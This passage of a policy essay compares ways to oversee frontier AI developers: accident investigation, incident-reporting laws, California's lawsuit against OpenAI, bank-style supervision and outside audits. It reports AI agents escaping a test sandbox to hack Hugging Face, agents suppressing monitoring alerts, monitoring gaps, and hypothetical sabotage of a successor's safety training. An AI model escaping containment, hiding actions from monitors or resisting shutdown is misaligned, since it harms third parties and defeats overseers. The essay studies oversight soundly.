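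The NTSB then asks the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to lend it technical experts, since few outsiders know the aircraft as well. It excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. It normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month. The final report sets out the evidence, a probable cause and recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, and only a regulator or a court can compel changes. However, the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any recommendations addressed to the department.

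People talk to the NTSB partly because it investigates accidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Federal law bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the Board's report as evidence, so an engineer can help the Board understand a mistake without the report being used against them in such a suit. Victims can still sue and draw on the underlying facts.

A review board for AI would have some advantages over the NTSB. A developer can store every command an agent issues, and investigators could run the same model hundreds of times in a copy of the same environment to see how often it misbehaves, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. To do this, investigators would need the logs, the exact checkpoint and the sandbox settings. The company owns all of these, and its staff might change any of them the next day. The board would also have to work faster than the NTSB, which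 took about 17 months to finish investigating the Alaska Airlines accident. A frontier developer may replace its best model more than once in that time.

The NTSB also works alongside a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and inspects airlines and factories. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers and listed the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing factor. Aviation's safety record is good evidence that investigating accidents is worthwhile, but we cannot tell from it whether investigations would be enough without the inspectors.

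### Reports of accidents that did not happen

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

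The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which had no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

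In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the scheme lowers the burden of complaining and gives the informant something in return. It also suits aviation unusually well because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft along the same routes, so one crew's mistake is a useful warning to the others and NASA can keep the reporter anonymous. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report that agents had got out of a certain kind of sandbox might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without any names. Reporters in AI may also have more to fear from their employer than from the regulator, because an engineer would often be reporting the company's mistake, whereas a pilot reports a personal one. That engineer needs protection from dismissal, and immunity from government penalties does little to help.

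### What the reporting laws require

Legislators have adopted parts of this approach for AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market.

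| Law | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
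| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. This is the closest of the three to a full investigation procedure, though the company investigates itself unless the AI Office uses its own powers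 to demand information.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report regularly, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. This is a limited form of continuous monitoring, and it covers the stage of a model's life that outsiders find hardest to see. However, the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the office has no duty to check either against the company's records.

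These laws do less about the later steps. None of them creates an investigation board separate from the regulator or the prosecutor. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the details removed. This protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but it also makes it hard for an engineer at one company to learn from a failure at another, which is much of the purpose of the aviation system. The penalties are also modest. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

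The state laws may not last in their present form. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but she had not published a text by 26 November.

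### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is not clear that any of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the incident.

Under SB 53, the term "critical safety incident" applies when people die or are injured because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or because a developer lost control of a model. It also applies to a catastrophe, for which the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these harms.

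Another clause applies even if no one is harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. California could argue that the exception does not apply because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that its agents bypassed a technical barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe was no greater than before. Both readings are plausible, and OpenAI first decides which is right.

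The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property as well as harm to health, infrastructure and fundamental rights. But the EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to unreleased models.

The problem is clearest in a bill introduced because of the breach. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

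The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, covers most of the steps in a review triggered by an incident. A company would report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists grounds for an emergency order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The department would have to match its order to the danger, and might start by restricting one capability. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and officials could check its compliance through audits and on-site inspections. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

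All of this depends on a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in a structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, that took more than $100 million of computing to train, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a model still inside the laboratory. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a test of two models, one of them unreleased, so the other might have met the commercial conditions. The exclusion for testing still appears to leave the breach out, and Broadband Breakfast lists this as an open question. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, but in late November it was still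 in the House Homeland Security Committee.

There is a sensible reason for the exclusion. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour many times a day, and a company that had to report every success would either overwhelm the department or test less. The drafters could keep that protection and close the gap by making the exclusion depend on where the effects occurred. An agent's attack on a dummy server inside the sandbox would count as a successful test, but reaching somebody else's computer would count as an accident, whatever the company was doing at the time. Aviation rules similarly treat substantial damage to an aircraft as an accident on both training and commercial flights.

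### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can act after an incident without a special law on AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that Pennsylvania was joining a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company.

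Bonta relies on two general laws in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while it failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that the company allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission.

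The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. A company that had said nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception, so other developers might promise less. SB 53 limits this option because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means an interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Factories that pollute a river are a traditional example. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to firms, public bodies and internet users outweighs their benefit to society. One advantage of this theory is that it lets a state act against a danger spread over many people who might not sue individually. But public nuisance cases can be very slow. One that Californian counties and cities brought against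 makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance, and for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations.

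The deterrent effect depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of this size. If the court instead counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had based the penalties on hundreds of thousands of separate violations. A company cannot easily predict which method a court will choose, so liability is a weaker guide to how much to spend on safety.

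OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out for a problem its competitors share. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. This does not settle whether the earlier testing was lawful, but OpenAI's objection does identify a real unfairness in waiting for incidents, because the first company that outsiders catch bears the burden while others with the same weakness carry on. No court has ruled on either claim. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI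 over model security, public safety*.

The dispute over evidence shows how much a lawsuit differs from an NTSB investigation. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. Whoever is right, a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as its lawyers think it can.

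A developer that faces liability also has reason to publish less. The Associated Press notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that disclosing such problems gives prosecutors evidence. This creates a conflict for supporters of incident-triggered review, who want liability to act as a deterrent but also want companies to share what they learn from failures. Aviation protects investigators' reports and people who admit honest mistakes, while still allowing airlines to be sued for what they did. An AI law could do the same, but it would need an investigating body whose reports were worth protecting.

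If Bonta wins, the result may be closer to ongoing supervision than to a single review. He wants the court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe, and inadequate monitoring is one of his main complaints, so an order would probably require the company to watch its agents more closely. The judge would need a way to check compliance, and American regulators have previously used regular reports and outside assessors for this. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement put Facebook under a 20-year order that required an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years. A similar order would give OpenAI an outside overseer for years, while competitors running the same kinds of test would have none until they had an incident of their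 own.

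## The case for continuous government supervision

Bonta's suit could lead to an outside overseer for one developer. Supporters of continuous government supervision want an overseer for every frontier developer before anything goes wrong, and their main model is bank supervision. Wills makes the fullest case for this in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) and in a shorter summary of it.

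### Why officials would need discretion as well as information

Most regulators enforce existing rules. A supervisor in Wills's sense can also read a company's internal documents, sit in on its meetings and interview employees at any level, without first suspecting the company of anything. She can then decide how to respond to what she learns.

The power to ask for information and the power to act on it depend on each other. An official who may only collect a fixed list of documents needs little judgement, but one who may ask for whatever seems relevant has to decide what is relevant. If she couldn't act on the answers, she might fully understand a danger and be unable to do anything about it. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe bank supervision as government and banks managing financial risk together, and argue that the government cannot give up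 control of the risk that remains.

Wills argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work.

He thinks frontier AI qualifies, partly because rules about it become outdated so quickly. A detailed law on chatbots passed in early 2023 might have required developers to test whether a model gave users dangerous instructions, but it would probably not have covered agents working inside the developer's own network. A supervisor could have started asking about agents as soon as engineers began to use them. Officials also know much less about AI than the companies do, and regular contact would help them learn.

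Wills also presents supervision as a way to avoid regulating too early. He accepts that many of the risks, especially the most serious, are still speculative. Officials could build expertise now and leave strict rules until the evidence justified them. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar argument for a lighter policy. He would begin with whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates, which he thinks would improve security without significantly harming innovation.

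Bullock's policy would give the government some of the information a supervisor would have, but little of the discretion to act on it. Officials who discovered a danger might need a new law to stop it, which could take months. But they would also have less power to block harmless work or treat companies arbitrarily, both of which Wills lists as drawbacks of supervision.

### From a training threshold to a revoked licence

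A supervisor needs legal authority over the company. Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would have to open its records, but it would not have to prove in advance that the model was safe, which it could hardly do before the model existed.

This avoids a problem that Kwon and Casper described, in which a regulator needs a company's documents to show that it has the right to demand them. A developer plans a large training run well in advance and knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it also knows whether the law applies.

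The threshold would need regular revision. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because computing power is an imperfect guide to capability, ARI would have the regulator review the figure on a fixed cycle. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate whole companies, which would also let a supervisor ask about a capable model below the threshold.

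Wills expects officials supervising a developer to start by reading regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and asking for more detail when something looks worrying. They might also pass on good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes to a system or delay its release, and in an extreme case revoke the developer's licence. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had set out a similar range of powers for a supervisory authority in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), from publicly naming a company to revoking its licence.

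Most contact between supervisors and companies would probably stay informal. A company usually prefers a private conversation to a formal order, and a supervisor who will need its cooperation next month has reason to ask only for what she needs. The relationship can also become too comfortable, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees.

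ARI would put tighter limits on the strongest powers. Only senior officials in offices named by the law could issue an emergency order, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials may struggle to gather that evidence for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

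### How bank and nuclear supervisors work

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns teams to individual banks. In 2014 each of the eight largest banks had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people. The teams spent most of their time reading daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from their bank. They also met its staff regularly, from board members to specialists in one line of business. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who described this work in 2015, say a supervisor might ask in such a meeting, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

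Bank supervisors mainly examine how a bank manages its risks, and leave its managers to decide which risks to take. For instance, they don't approve each loan, but they want to know who at the bank can refuse one. Occasionally they examine the bank's own data in depth, when a subject is especially important or they suspect that the regular reports are misleading. They plan these examinations each year. Since the 2008 financial crisis they have also done more "horizontal" examinations, which look at one subject across several banks, because a team focused on a single bank can miss a danger that builds up between banks.

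In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposes a team like this for every frontier developer. He wants supervisors to be present from the early stages of a model's design, and he would move the chief examiner to another company after three years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, allows five years, but Hughes thinks AI changes too quickly for that.

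The banking model is itself disputed. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, warned in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* of growing pressure to scale back examiner coverage and to redefine "unsafe and unsound", the legal standard for much of what examiners do. Barr thinks both changes would make it harder for examiners to act in time.

Nuclear supervision relies more on having inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. The plant's owner has to give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests, read the control room's logs and listen to managers planning the day's work. Specialists from regional offices visit to carry out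 inspections that need particular expertise.

A power plant inspector can see a leaking valve, but someone walking round a data centre would learn little about what AI agents were doing there. Government supervisors could therefore do most of their work remotely, as British bank supervisors tend to. They might still visit the developer's offices to examine a model's internal workings, because copying the weights elsewhere would give thieves another place to steal them from.

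Routine reports and data feeds would leave a team time for unscheduled questions but only a few deep examinations, so it would have to choose carefully what to examine.

### An imagined quarter

Suppose a team of 15 supervises one developer under rules like ARI's. In its first week, the team receives a quarterly report on how much of the developer's research is done by AI agents. ARI would require figures that outsiders can audit, including the share of the agents' output that a human has examined. In the previous quarter, agents made 20,000 changes to the company's code and engineers reviewed 30 per cent of them. This quarter, agents made 60,000 changes and engineers reviewed 10 per cent. Engineers reviewed 6,000 changes in each quarter, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 14,000 to 54,000. A supervisor asks the head of research who accepted this increase and why.

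In the third week, an automated feed shows that the developer's monitoring software has flagged half as many agent actions as usual since Tuesday. The agents may be behaving better, or the software may be missing something. A supervisor calls the same day and learns that engineers have moved some agents to a new programming tool that the software doesn't cover. METR found a similar gap at Anthropic.

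Two weeks later the developer reports a material change in how it automates research. ARI would require this report within four business days. An unreleased model can now design and run training experiments by itself. The team chooses this change for its one deep examination of the quarter. Three specialists spend a month at the company's offices, where they plant 50 harmful actions among the agents' ordinary work. The monitoring software catches 31 of them.

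So far the supervisors have given no orders. In the tenth week they tell the developer's safety staff that they would like better results, and describe a competitor's method without naming the competitor. The developer agrees to try it, but in the meantime wants to let the new model edit its own training code. The supervisors ask the developer to wait until they have repeated the test. If it refused, they could formally delay the internal deployment. The developer waits and improves the software, which catches 47 of 50 planted actions in the last week. The supervisors raise no further objection.

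None of these events would have triggered a post-incident review, because nobody outside the company had been harmed. But the supervisors relied largely on the company's own figures. If its engineers had discussed the monitoring gap only in person and kept sending the usual number of flags, the feed would have looked normal. Spot checks make such concealment riskier but do not rule it out. The imaginary supervisors also knew what a sudden fall in flags might mean, and a real agency would have to hire people with that knowledge.

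### Whether the reasons for supervision apply to AI

Few industries are under dedicated, continuous government supervision. Supporters of extending it to frontier AI argue that the technology shares the features that justify such supervision in banking and nuclear power, and may have some of them in a more extreme form.

Companies learn to satisfy predictable checks. In the months before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, which made it look less indebted in its published accounts. An AI developer could similarly tune a model to tests it knew were coming, or restrict its agents during the week of an audit. Hughes suggests adapting the stress tests that the Federal Reserve gives large banks. Officials would devise an unfamiliar emergency, such as an AI system taking over an electricity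 grid, and the company's staff would have to show that they could override or shut down the system. The risk that companies will prepare for known checks is a good reason to let supervisors surprise them and ask new questions, but a weaker reason for constant contact, because an unannounced visit once a year would also be a surprise.

The complexity of frontier AI developers is a reason to assign a supervisory team to one company and keep it there. A newcomer may need months to learn which committee makes a decision, or that two departments use the same word for different tests. However, developers don't fully understand why their models behave as they do, so supervisors can't learn this from them. Supervisors can still find out whether a company's managers are acting as if they understood the models fully.

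How often supervisors need to check a developer depends on how quickly a weakness can cause harm. Suppose a weakness appears on a random day and causes harm 30 days later, and any check during those 30 days would find it. An annual check has about an 8 per cent chance of finding it in time (30 ÷ 365), a quarterly check has about a 33 per cent chance, and a check every 30 days always finds it. If the harm comes after three days, even a weekly check will miss the weakness more than half the time. Automated controls may be the only thing fast enough to prevent such harm, so supervisors would have to make sure beforehand that the controls worked.

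Supervisors can be slow too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes their planning as traditionally annual, manual and bureaucratic, with most priorities carried over from the previous cycle. An AI agency that also planned annually could read new reports daily and still take a year to change what it looked for.

Continuous supervision is expensive, so the possible harm has to be large to justify it. The harm from banking crises is well documented. Barr puts the American losses from the global financial crisis at nearly 9 million jobs and 8 million foreclosed homes. AI has caused nothing comparable, and supporters of supervision mostly assume that it could. That uncertainty favours starting with Bullock's cheaper powers. But if officials would need years to learn to supervise a developer, waiting for proof of a catastrophic risk could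 leave them unprepared for it.

There are few enough frontier developers for the government to assign a supervisory team to each, as bank regulators do with large banks. If each of the five to ten developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted had a team of 15 to 20, the government would need between 75 and 200 people. It would need many more if computing became so cheap that dozens of companies could build dangerous models. ARI expects the workload to grow and would eventually let accredited private examiners take on more of it, while the government kept a share of the examinations in every area of risk.

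Serious harm could come from a model before anyone outside the company has used it, and this is the argument for continuous supervision that depends most on the nature of AI. An agent that helps build its successor might sabotage the successor's safety training, or thieves might steal a model that the developer never meant to release. Wills points out that supervisors could learn about new capabilities before a company announced them, and see how it was using them in its own work. Scheduled auditors or embedded assessors could do this too if they had enough access, so the argument supports early outside access more clearly than it supports a government agency. But a government supervisor would have the advantage of a legal right to stay after the company wanted her to leave.

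### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

Banking and nuclear power have established measures of risk that AI lacks. A bank can estimate its "value at risk", for example the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. Nobody has an accepted equivalent for a frontier model, so two experts may look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe. A supervisor who sides with one expert may look arbitrary to the other.

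Supervisors in banking and nuclear power started work before they had agreed measures of safety. The United States has had national bank examiners since the 1860s, but federal regulators did not set explicit minimum ratios of capital to assets until 1981. The government had been licensing nuclear power plants for well over a decade when a 1975 study made the first detailed estimates of how likely core damage was. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes that when banks had no quantitative rules for capital and liquidity, supervisors in effect decided how much risk of failure to accept in return for more lending. On this account, the lack of agreed measures makes a supervisor's judgement more necessary.

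Bank examiners already have to judge how banks use AI, and on 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help them. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has no mandatory scoring formula. Examiners may consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the system can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments might therefore worry them more than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A supervisor of AI developers could ask similar questions about the permissions a company gives its agents.

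But a nineteenth-century bank examiner could at least count the cash and check whether borrowers were repaying their loans. Supervisors of AI developers would have less evidence that their judgments were right. If they delayed a model and no disaster followed, the developer could say the delay had been pointless, and the supervisors might be unable to prove otherwise. The objection is therefore more serious when supervisors give orders than when they ask questions. An official doesn't need an agreed measure of risk to ask why nobody reviews 90 per cent of the code that agents write, but she would need strong evidence to keep a model off the market for six months.

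### What governments have done

The European Union has gone furthest in supervising AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information from a company, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has issued its first binding requests for information, and a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

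These powers would be of little use if the Commission didn't know what to ask about. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI values the Act's incident reports partly because they can alert officials to models they have no meaningful knowledge of. The Institute also notes that the Commission will focus on whether companies that signed the code of practice are keeping to it, and that it has told them they can expect "increased trust". The Commission therefore has information powers and discretion, but the Act does not require it to assign a team to each developer. Much of what it learns will come from reports about a particular model or incident, so the European system falls between continuous supervision and review after a trigger.

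The US executive branch has said it will not make licensing mandatory. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set out a voluntary 30-day process in which the government reviews highly capable models in advance. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, officials will identify "covered frontier models" using benchmarks that had yet to be developed and may remain classified. Developers of those models would then work with the government and selected partners on secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

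The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this "voluntary" process amounts to licensing in practice. It says the order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. ARI similarly reports that the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, the government already exercises some of a supervisor's discretion over American developers, but under rules they can't read. This secrecy makes it hard for companies to prepare for tests and prevents the public from judging whether the standards are sensible.

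Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to require AI companies to hold federal charters modelled on those of national banks. She released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026, though Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that in late November it was still a framework and had not been introduced as a bill. Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years. Their executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

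Jayapal would also require companies to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and obtain approval before releasing them. This is stricter than Wills's proposal, under which a supervised company could generally release a model unless officials intervened. Her framework also covers much more than safety. For example, it would give a union representative a seat on each company's board and stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Wills warns that a supervisor with too many duties may pay less attention to the most serious risks. The framework also doesn't define "AI company". If the term covered thousands of companies, the government could not give each one a dedicated team, as it might with ten.

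There is also disagreement about who should write the rules. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, proposes a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, through which frontier developers would help write binding rules. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who has endorsed Jayapal's framework, opposes leaving companies to police themselves. She argues that Meta's experiments with self-governance, which began around 2018, seemed designed more to forestall government scrutiny than to change the company's behaviour. She wants mandatory testing and "truly independent supervision". The agency in the Lawfare proposal would partly meet her objection if it could inspect developers' records itself rather than rely on what the self-regulatory organisation told it.

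## The case for scheduled audits and outside assessors inside the companies

Private specialists could do much of the monitoring that Wills and Hughes want government officials to do. Under this middle position, experts who work for neither the developer nor the state examine the developer regularly and publish their findings. Citizens need to take notice only when a report alarms them, and officials only when a problem requires their powers. Investors already rely on a similar arrangement. Few shareholders could check a multinational's ledgers, but they can read its auditor's conclusions, and they tend to worry if the auditor resigns.

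Lippmann asked for much the same thing, a running audit that almost no voters would read. Today's supporters disagree about how often assessors should inspect a company and how much it should show them. Some would start with an annual visit, while others want assessors to work inside the company all year.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They don't think publishing more information would be enough, because many of the details could help a thief or a competitor, and most readers would need an expert to interpret them.

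The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. An auditor who tested only a model might see it refuse every dangerous request and would not learn that dozens of employees can copy its weights.

An "audit" can mean a week of test questions or years of access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how much the auditor had to take on trust.

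At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the organisation. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out any substantive deception. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit because the necessary technical tools and organisations don't exist.

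A developer might claim that its monitoring software covers everything its agents do. A low-level audit might test the software on a sample of activity that the company supplies. A more demanding audit might compare the sample with internal records and ask engineers what it leaves out. To rule out deception, auditors would have to establish that no agents were running on computers missing from the records. Proving that no such agents exist is much harder than testing what the company supplies, which helps explain why AAL-4 is not yet achievable.

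Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, the auditor's approval would expire if the company later changed a system's permissions. They would use automated monitoring to catch changes in things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration, and occasional deep reviews to assess governance and safety culture.

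Audits also need clear standards. An accountant can apply detailed accounting rules, but a developer that has promised only to take "appropriate" precautions can easily pass an audit of its promises. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that without good standards, auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

### Access like an employee's

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose placing assessors inside the company. An outsider who works remotely usually tests a copy of a model, perhaps in a copy of the environment where the company uses it, and may be unable to tell whether the copy is accurate. The real systems also keep changing. An assessor in the office can examine the live version and ask engineers in person why it behaves oddly.

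Working on site can also be more secure. Remote assessors need credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals them might reach the model. An assessor using a company laptop in a locked room can be shown more, with less risk that information leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues add that assessors who are already inside when an incident happens can start investigating sooner, because they know the systems and their lawyers have already agreed the terms.

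They divide the design of such an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) | At least these three |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
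| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | A standing arrangement, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| On what terms? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
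| What should they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom should they tell about a serious problem? | No one in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if these fail |

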